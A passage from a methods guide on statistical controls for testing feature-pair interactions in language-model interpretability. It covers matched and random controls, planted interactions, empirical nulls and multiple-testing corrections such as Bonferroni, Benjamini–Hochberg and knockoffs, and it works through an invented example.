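*DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large difference between targeted edits and a control, based on a single draw of the control. The method ranks the columns of a model's weight matrices by their estimated effect on a concept, such as a country or profession, and edits the top columns to suppress the concept, promote it or replace it with another. The control edited the same number of other columns, chosen for similar length, and pushed them in random directions by the same amount. The researchers tested 21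 models and counted how often the model's written answer changed as intended. Averaged over 144 settings, the targeted edits succeeded 30.82% of the time and the control 3.13%.

Cui and colleagues drew one random control for each edit, which they describe as a reference control, not a null distribution. The average covers many models and concepts, so a second draw would be unlikely to close a gap of almost 28 percentage points. But with one control per edit, the lowest possible rank p-value for any single edit is 1/2, and there is no way to estimate how much the control's success rate varies between draws. They also tuned the edit strength using the chosen columns, on the same ten concepts they tested, and then applied that strength to the random columns, which could have given the chosen columns an advantage. Because the control changes both the columns and the direction, it can't show which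 of the two matters.

Another analysis in the same paper shows the value of repeating a random control. Cui and colleagues grouped weights by their estimated effects on the output and calculated a score from the groups. The score had a rank correlation of 0.904 with the capabilities of 48 models. They then shuffled the group labels 128 times. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.216 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and none reached 0.904, so the rank p-value is 1/129 = 0.008. This establishes that the grouping matters, but random labels were an easy control to beat. Grouping the weights by their raw values instead gave a correlation of 0.800, and the interval for the difference from 0.904 included zero.

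Prompts need to be resampled, as controls do. Researchers can score the candidate and all the controls on several samples of prompts and see how far the candidate's percentile moves. The controls need rescoring too because a new sample can raise or lower every pair's score together. Ma and colleagues ran a comparable check on their pairwise models, which kept their advantage across 20 repeated splits of the data.

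### Pairs with a known answer

Held-out controls test the comparison as a whole. It also helps to have cases where the correct score is known exactly.

Some interactions must be zero because the computation is additive by construction. The simplest case is measuring the activation's projection onto a fixed direction immediately after the intervention. At that point the features' contributions have only been added together, so the four-run formula should return zero for every pair, as Ma and colleagues found when they made the rest of the model linear. A clearly non-zero result points to a bug, such as including the SAE's reconstruction error in three of the runs but not the fourth.

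This check can also show how much rounding matters. Many language models run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which the possible values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the four logits are near 20, rounding can shift each by up to 0.0625, and the interaction by up to 0.25. That is more than three times the median control score of 0.07 in the invented example. At least the final logits should therefore be calculated in 32-bit precision, and a few pairs are worth rerunning with the whole model in 32 bits.

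Planted interactions test the opposite case, where an interaction is known to exist. In the easy version, researchers choose some ordinary control pairs and add a known amount to the output of the run with both features present. This tests the ranking but not the interventions. In a more demanding version, they edit the model so that a later layer adds a small push towards the output token whenever both features are present, then run the entire procedure without specifying which pairs they changed. This can reveal problems in how the study chooses tokens or averages its scores. For example, if the planted effect is 0.5 logits but occurs on only one in 50 of the averaged tokens, the score will rise by only 0.01.

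Planted interactions are necessary because a well-calibrated test can still have low power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A procedure that ignored the model and returned a random number between 0 and 1 as its p-value would pass every test of uniformity, but it couldn't distinguish real interactions from controls. *Size, power and false discovery rates* treats calibration and power as separate calculations.

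The invented example probably has low power. Since 61 reference controls score 0.42 or more, a pair needs a score higher than 0.42 to reach a p-value of 0.05. Adding an interaction of 0.30 logits to a typical control would raise its score only from 0.07 to 0.37. The test would miss more than half of planted interactions of that size, even though 0.30 is about four times the typical control score. Researchers should report the share missed beside any negative result, because otherwise readers can't tell whether an interaction is absent or too small for the test to detect.

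### Controls that contain real interactions

Gao and Zhao expected no effect in their control proteins because the treatment shouldn't reach the parts of the cell where those proteins are found. Researchers who study feature pairs rarely have an equivalent reason to expect no interaction in their controls. A control pair is usually just one that nobody has proposed as related, and some of these pairs will have real interactions.

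Strongly interacting pairs among the controls make the test conservative. If they make up 3% of the controls, a candidate that scores below them will have a p-value of about 0.03 or higher, no matter how many controls the researchers add.

Held-out controls don't reveal this problem because they contain the same proportion of real interactions as the reference controls, so their p-values are still uniform. Deleting the highest scores doesn't solve it either, because that would make the test too lenient. Gao and Zhao show that some methods for testing many hypotheses remain valid when a few negative controls are wrongly chosen. Researchers can at least plant an interaction to measure how much the contamination reduces the test's power.

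Control pairs that interact contaminate the control distribution only if the claim is that the tested pair interacts and the controls are supposed to represent pairs that don't. If the claim is that the tested pair interacts more than comparable pairs do, the interacting controls belong in the comparison.

### Differences that held-out controls cannot reveal

Even when the p-values of held-out controls are uniform, the candidates' p-values can be too low if the candidates differ from all the controls on an unmeasured property. For example, researchers may notice candidate pairs because their features have unusually clear meanings, and such features might interact more strongly with other features in general. In *Rejoinder*, Efron adds this kind of preselection to his list of reasons to distrust a textbook null distribution.

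A study with many candidates can look for such a difference in the candidates themselves. Efron (2004), in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, argues that researchers who test hundreds or thousands of cases and expect few real effects should estimate the null distribution from the data. He calls this estimate the empirical null, as opposed to the theoretical null that applies to a single test.

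Efron's main example concerns 1,391 patients with HIV. For each of 6 drugs and 74 sites in the virus's genome, a regression produced a z-score for whether the drug causes mutations at that site, giving 444 z-scores. In theory, the z-scores should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 where the drug has no effect. Efron fitted a smooth curve to the histogram of z-scores and estimated the null distribution from its central peak, taking the mean from the peak's position and the standard deviation from its curvature. The estimated mean was −0.35 and the estimated standard deviation was 1.20.

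With the theoretical null, 53 cases had an estimated chance of less than 10% of being uninteresting. Switching to the empirical null reduced that number to 35. For a z-score of about −3, the switch raised the estimated chance from 10% to 61%.

Real effects could widen the central peak. Efron calculates that if no more than 10% of the cases have real effects, they can raise the peak's standard deviation to at most 1.04. Nearly 30% would need to have real effects for it to reach 1.20. He therefore suspects that unobserved covariates, such as the patients' ages and earlier treatments, widen the peak.

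Shuffling the data doesn't necessarily solve this. When Efron randomly reassigned the patients' drug records, the shuffled z-scores had a standard deviation of 0.965, even further from 1.20. To explain why, he describes a hypothetical set of experiments, each with an accidental difference between its treatment and control groups. Shuffling the group labels mixes the two groups, so the shuffled scores don't include the variation that difference causes. In one version, the real null distribution is √2 times as wide as the shuffled one, so a two-sided 5% test based on the shuffled distribution would give false positives about 17% of the time.

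According to Efron, such a difference counts as noise if it would not recur when the experiment is repeated. For feature pairs, a difference that arises only from the chosen prompts is noise and should disappear with new prompts, while a tendency of the two features to interact on any suitable prompts is part of the result.

To apply Efron's method to feature pairs, researchers would convert each candidate's rank p-value into a z-score and look at the centre of the histogram of z-scores. If the candidates are mostly ordinary pairs and the controls suit them, the centre should have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. A mean of 0.5 would suggest that the candidates as a group differ from their controls, possibly in an unmeasured property. The method needs at least a few hundred candidates, so it doesn't work for the single pair in the invented example.

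The main objection to an empirical null is that it can treat real effects as background, because modest interactions in many candidates will shift or widen the central peak. Efron estimated that of the true effects behind the 444 z-scores, 60.8% were zero, 28.6% were small but not zero, and 10.6% were clearly large. The data can't show whether the small effects are worth reporting. If they are, the theoretical null is right and about 174 of the 444 cases stand out. Otherwise, the empirical null is about right.

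This objection is particularly serious for interactions inside language models, because small interactions seem to be common and researchers often screen candidates to find real ones. The assumption that at most 10% are real may then be badly wrong. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* reports that one way of fitting the central peak is nearly unbiased when at least 90% of cases are null, but a screened list may not meet that condition.

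Fitting the null also introduces errors. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that even a seemingly negligible error in the estimate can greatly change the results. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) states that Efron's method assumes a normal null distribution, and proposes a method that assumes only a symmetric one. Raw interaction scores with a long upper tail meet neither assumption. The paper also describes dependence between tests as a formidable unsolved challenge, and this problem applies to candidate pairs that share features.

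Matched controls are therefore the better basis for the main test, and the empirical null can serve as a diagnostic. If the centre of the candidates' distribution is clearly shifted or too wide, researchers should look for a property that distinguishes the candidates from the controls and match on it too. If they can't find one, they can report the results under both nulls, and readers who doubt that modest interactions are widespread can rely on the stricter null.

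## Deciding which pairs to report

A study with enough candidate pairs to estimate an empirical null also has enough to produce many low p-values by chance. In a full search of a 16,384-feature dictionary, about 134,000 pairs would have p-values of 0.001 or less even if none were special.

Short lists have the same problem. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives the chance of at least one false positive among m independent tests at level α as 1 − (1 − α)^m. Suppose the pair that scored 0.42 logits was one of 200 that the researchers proposed from the features' descriptions before scoring any. If no candidate is special, they should expect about 10 false positives at α = 0.05, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%.

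### Three ways to correct for many tests

The usual corrections answer different questions, and a false discovery here means a reported pair for which the null hypothesis is true.

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | How likely is it that the list contains any false discovery? |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | What share of the reported pairs should we expect to be false discoveries? |
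| Maximum-score test | Would a search of this size among unrelated pairs have produced a score this high? |

The family-wise error rate is the chance of reporting at least one false discovery. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below α by setting the p-value threshold at α/m, where m is the number of candidate pairs. With 200 candidates and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The correction works however the tests depend on each other, but it is strict, which may suit a researcher who plans to spend months on one reported pair.

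The expected share of false discoveries among the reported pairs is the false discovery rate (FDR), and it counts as zero when a study reports nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure controls it as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Report the k pairs with the smallest p-values.

For example, the cutoff for 20 reported pairs is 0.05 × 20/200 = 0.005. If all 200 candidates were ordinary, about 200 × 0.005 = 1 of them would fall below that cutoff by chance, which is 5% of the 20 reported pairs.

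The FDR is an average over the list, so some discoveries can have a much higher chance of being false than the target, as *Estimating the local false discovery rate under an unknown symmetric null* (2026) points out. In a list of 20 pairs, 15 might each have a 1% chance of being false and the other five a 17% chance, which averages 5%. A 5% FDR therefore doesn't guarantee that a pair picked from the bottom of the list has a 95% chance of being a true discovery.

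The maximum-score test controls the family-wise error rate, like Bonferroni, but also accounts for dependence between scores. In the version Hemerik describes, researchers resample the data many times and rescore every candidate on each resample. They record the highest score from each resample and from the original data, then use the 95th percentile of these maxima as a threshold. After reporting the candidates above it, they can remove them and repeat the calculation, which may lower the threshold for the rest. The search for introspective features in Qwen3-1.7B used the same idea.

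Researchers can replicate the whole list of pairs, since an interaction test has no labels to shuffle. They replace every feature with a matched one, use the same replacement wherever the original feature occurs, and score the 200 new pairs on the same prompts. If a feature belongs to 12 candidate pairs, its replacement belongs to 12 control pairs, which preserves the overlap. Researchers first need to put the scores on a common scale, such as z-scores within strata, because otherwise nearly every maximum would come from the strata with large contributions. This design can match features on frequency and contribution size, but it won't match pairs on cosine.

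### How many controls 200 candidates need

With 999 controls, the smallest possible rank p-value is 0.001. The BH limits for the first three p-values are 0.00025, 0.0005 and 0.00075, so BH can't report one, two or three pairs, however high they score. It can report four if all four beat every control. (It could also report eight pairs with p-values of 0.002.)

For a candidate to be the only discovery, its smallest possible p-value must be at most 0.05/200. The number of controls plus one must therefore be at least 200/0.05 = 4,000, so the candidate needs at least 3,999 controls. Lee, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *Compound p-values for competition-based testing*, give the same condition for Bonferroni. In a search of all 134 million pairs, a lone discovery would need about 2.7 billion controls.

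Using more control pairs requires a larger pool of features and more model runs. If 5% of the pool's features match each member of a pair, 3,999 matched pairs require a pool of roughly 1,280 features, twice as many as 999 pairs do. At 50 prompts and four runs per prompt, scoring 3,999 controls for each of 200 candidates would take about 160 million runs, before any savings from runs that several pairs share.

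Researchers can use fewer controls by drawing extra ones only for candidates whose first p-value is below a cutoff fixed in advance, such as 0.01. The other candidates keep their first p-values. This doesn't create extra false positives, because a candidate's final p-value can be below the cutoff only if it was computed with the larger set of controls.

**Pooling within strata.** If a stratum contains 20 candidates with 999 different controls each, pooling gives 19,980 controls and a smallest possible p-value of about 0.00005. But every pooled control must be a fair comparison for every candidate, so the held-out checks should show no trend in percentiles within the stratum.

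Lee and colleagues reanalyse a tissue study that shows how pooling controls can fail. A model predicted gene expression across a gastric cancer sample, and the controls came from small measured regions. The sample had 15 tissue types, in different proportions inside and outside those regions, so a single pool would have given badly miscalibrated p-values. The original researchers used separate controls for each type, which left some types with too few, and so ran BH separately within each type.

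Running BH separately in each stratum doesn't generally control the FDR of the combined list. Suppose 200 candidates fall into 40 strata of five, and only one stratum contains real interactions. BH can produce a false report in up to 5% of the other 39 strata, or about two of them. If the stratum with real interactions contributes two real pairs, about half of the combined list is false. Researchers should calculate p-values within strata but run BH once, on all 200 candidates.

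Testing fewer candidate pairs reduces the number of controls needed. With 50 candidates, the Bonferroni limit is 0.001, so 999 controls are enough for one pair to pass even if no others do. Researchers have to shorten the list without looking at the scores they will use in the test.

**Competition.** Lee and colleagues develop another option for studies with few controls per candidate. Each candidate competes with its own n controls, and only the highest scorer in each group goes forward. An ordinary candidate wins with probability 1/(n + 1), so for every n groups that a control wins, we should expect about one that an ordinary candidate wins by luck. For a score threshold t, the estimated share of false discoveries is therefore

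[(1 + control winners at or above t) / n] / (candidate winners at or above t).

Suppose each candidate has 20 controls, and nine candidate winners and seven control winners score at least t. The estimate is ((7 + 1)/20)/9 = 0.044, so the researchers can report all nine candidates at a 5% FDR. This takes only 4,000 control scores. They can even report a single candidate if it has the highest score of any winner. A pair like the one at 0.42 would often beat its 20 controls by luck, but it would be unlikely to reach the final list because many control winners would score at least as high.

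The method controls the FDR at the target when every candidate has the same number of controls. For unequal numbers, Lee and colleagues prove weaker limits, though the FDR often stayed at the target in their simulations and real-data tests. The proofs also assume that an ordinary candidate and its controls are interchangeable given the scores in all the other groups. Pairs that share features may violate this assumption.

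### Candidates that came from a search

The 200 candidates in the example came from feature descriptions. Many studies instead score a large number of pairs and keep the highest-scoring ones, which invalidates p-values computed from those same scores.

Suppose researchers score all 11,175 pairs from a pool of 150 features, keep the top 200 and compare those with random controls from the same pool. The candidates are the top 1.8% by construction, so almost all of them will have p-values of about 0.02 or less. The BH limit for the largest of the 200 p-values is 0.05, so researchers using BH would report the entire list even if no pair were special.

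Testing on new prompts removes the part of a high score that came from a lucky choice of prompts. Researchers should split the text in half by document, keep copies of the same passage in the same half, and fix the pool, the calipers and the sign of the test before looking at the second half. High scores will usually fall on the new prompts. If half of the variance between pairs came from the prompts, a pair that scored 0.80 in a stratum with a mean of 0.12 should score about 0.46 on new prompts.

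New prompts don't remove lasting differences between pairs, though. Some pairs will top any distribution, and if scores are stable, the same 200 will again rank near the top and BH will again report most of them. These pairs would indeed score higher than most, but they were chosen because they did. To claim that the search found something more, researchers need to put the controls through the same search.

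For example, they could run it on an SAE with a frozen decoder, keep its top 200 pairs too, and score both lists on new prompts. The two SAEs should have similar distributions of activation frequency and contribution size, since otherwise a gap between the lists' scores could come from differences in those properties.

### Pairs that share features

Two hundred pairs may contain far fewer than 400 features. If feature *i* has an unusually large contribution on the chosen prompts, all its pairs will tend to score high.

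Bonferroni still works when the tests are dependent, but it is stricter than necessary when the dependence is strong and positive. BH controls the FDR when the tests are independent, and also under a standard form of positive dependence in which low p-values tend to occur together. Even then, the false discoveries can come in batches, with most studies reporting none and a few reporting a dozen that all contain the same feature. Because the FDR is an average over studies, a reader can learn little from it about which kind of study they are reading.

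Resampling pairs as if they were independent would understate this uncertainty. Researchers can instead draw features with replacement and weight each pair by the number of times one feature was drawn multiplied by the number of times the other was. They should also resample the documents that supply the prompts, rather than individual tokens, because tokens from the same document are related. If the share of pairs above a threshold changes greatly between resamples, a few features or documents are probably responsible.

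Rerunning BH without each hub feature in turn is also worthwhile, where a hub is a feature that belongs to many of the reported pairs. Suppose BH reports 20 of 200 pairs, with a cutoff of 0.05 × 20/200 = 0.005, and a hub like the crosscoder's feature 562 appears in 12 of the reported pairs and in no other candidates. Removing the hub leaves eight reported pairs among 188 candidates, and the cutoff for eight is 0.05 × 8/188 = 0.0021. Any of the eight with a p-value between 0.0021 and 0.005 could drop out, because the low p-values of the hub's pairs had helped raise the original cutoff.

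### False-discovery control with negative-control datasets

Dependence is especially dangerous for methods that estimate false discoveries by counting how often controls score higher than the real candidates. The best-known of these methods uses knockoffs, which are artificial variables that resemble the real ones but have no relation to the outcome, so any apparent effect they have is a false alarm. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies knockoffs to the most active features of an SAE to find which ones carry information about a task's labels. It tests single features, but a similar rule can work for pairs.

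Give each candidate a signed score, such as its interaction minus that of one matched control. For an ordinary pair, a positive sign should be as likely as a negative one, so the large negative scores show roughly how many large positive scores are due to chance. The knockoff+ rule chooses the smallest threshold t at which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ q,

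where q is the target FDR. It then reports the scores at or above t. With q = 0.05, it can't report fewer than 20 pairs.

*Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the actual FDR can be well above the target if the scores share a source of noise. In one example, 11 ordinary scores are each 90% likely to be positive in one hidden state and 10% likely in another, and the two states are equally probable. Each score is positive half the time overall, but in the first state nearly all of them are often positive together. As a result, the actual FDR is 17% when the target is 10%. In a similar simulation with 90 ordinary scores and 10 real effects, the FDR was 44%. A batch of prompts that happens to suit the candidates could act as this kind of hidden state.

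The FDR can be high even when correlations are weak. If one shared factor gives every pair of ordinary scores a correlation of just 0.01, and there are no real effects, the FDR approaches 50% as the number of scores grows. Zhang also proves that a stricter rule that still uses only the two counts either fails for some dependent scores or never reports anything.

One repair that Zhang proposes uses separate datasets known to contain no real effects:

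1. Calculate the signed scores on many such datasets, which must be independent of each other and of the test data. Rescoring the test data doesn't count.
2. Put each score in a labelled group according to information that might predict its sign, such as whether most of the other scores are positive.
3. For each hypothesis and group, count how often the control scores are positive, and calculate an upper confidence limit U for that probability.
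4. Find the largest value of U/(1 − U), or use 1 if all the values are smaller, and divide the target FDR by it, after subtracting a small allowance for the chance that a limit is wrong.

If the highest limit is 0.60, the odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. With a target of 10% and an allowance of 1%, the researchers would run the rule at (10% − 1%)/1.5 = 6%.

The main condition is that controls and ordinary test scores have the same probability of a positive sign within each labelled group. The label must also capture everything that helps predict a score's sign from its size and from the other scores. Zhang warns that having controls does not ensure this. If the candidate prompts favour positive scores more than the control prompts do, the correction will be too small.

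This method would be hard to apply to feature pairs. It requires each position in the list to represent the same thing in every dataset, but researchers can't turn a candidate pair into an ordinary one. They could put a matched control in its place, but whether the requirement is met would then depend heavily on the matching. The method also needs a lot of data. With 200 pairs and two groups each, researchers must calculate 400 limits. Even if exactly half of 100 control scores are positive in every group, each limit is about 0.70 when the 400 limits share the 1% allowance equally. A 10% target then becomes about 4%, and uneven counts would lower it further. Replicating the whole list for a maximum-score test is probably more practical for most studies of pairs.

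### The invented example's final decision

The researchers tighten the caliper, draw 999 new matched controls per candidate and repeat the calibration check with new held-out pairs. This time 53 of 1,000 have p-values of 0.05 or less, close to the expected 50. They had also decided in advance to extend the controls to 9,999 for any candidate with a first p-value of 0.01 or less. The five lowest results are:

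| Rank | p-value with 999 controls | p-value with 9,999 controls | BH limit at a 5% FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.00050 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.00075 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.0021 | 0.00100 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.0034 | 0.00125 |

All the later p-values are above their limits too. BH reports three pairs with 9,999 controls but would have reported none with 999. Bonferroni would report only the first pair with 9,999 controls.

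The second and third pairs share a feature. When the researchers keep that feature and draw new matched partners for it, the second pair still scores significantly higher than the resulting pairs (p = 0.003), but the third doesn't (p = 0.21). They report all three as scoring higher than comparable pairs, and add that the third pair's score seems to come from the shared feature rather than from the pairing.

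The pair that scored 0.42 now has a p-value of 0.13, which is too high to report it as a discovery. Its earlier p-value of 0.004 against random controls would also have been too high if it were the only discovery, since the limit for a single discovery among 200 candidates is 0.00025. The pair stays in the full table of results.

### What to report

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Pool | Layers, entry rules, number of eligible features and pairs, random seed |
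| Matching properties | Properties, calipers, remaining differences after matching |
| Unmatched share | Share of candidates without enough controls, listed as untested |
| Number of controls | Controls per candidate, number of distinct features among them, any cap on reuse |
| Raw and normalised scores | The four outputs, the interaction, the control median, the percentile and the p-value |
| Calibration | Share of held-out controls with p-values of 0.05 or less, share of planted interactions missed |
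| Correction | Number of pairs searched, number tested, method and error rate |
| Failures | Failed checks, repairs, and the first control set at which each candidate stopped standing out |

The wording of a claim should go no further than the strongest control that the pair has passed, after correction and on prompts that played no part in choosing it:

| Strongest control passed | Wording that it supports |
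|---|---|
| None | "The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by this many logits." |
| Random pairs | "The interaction is larger than in most eligible pairs." |
| Matched pairs | "The interaction is larger than in most pairs with similar …", followed by the matched properties |
| Matched pairs, and matched new partners for each feature in turn | "The interaction is unusually large for this particular pairing." |

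Controls from frozen dictionaries or randomised models support a separate claim about what training contributed. A study can add that claim to any of these, but the claim can't make up for a pair's failure in a matched comparison.
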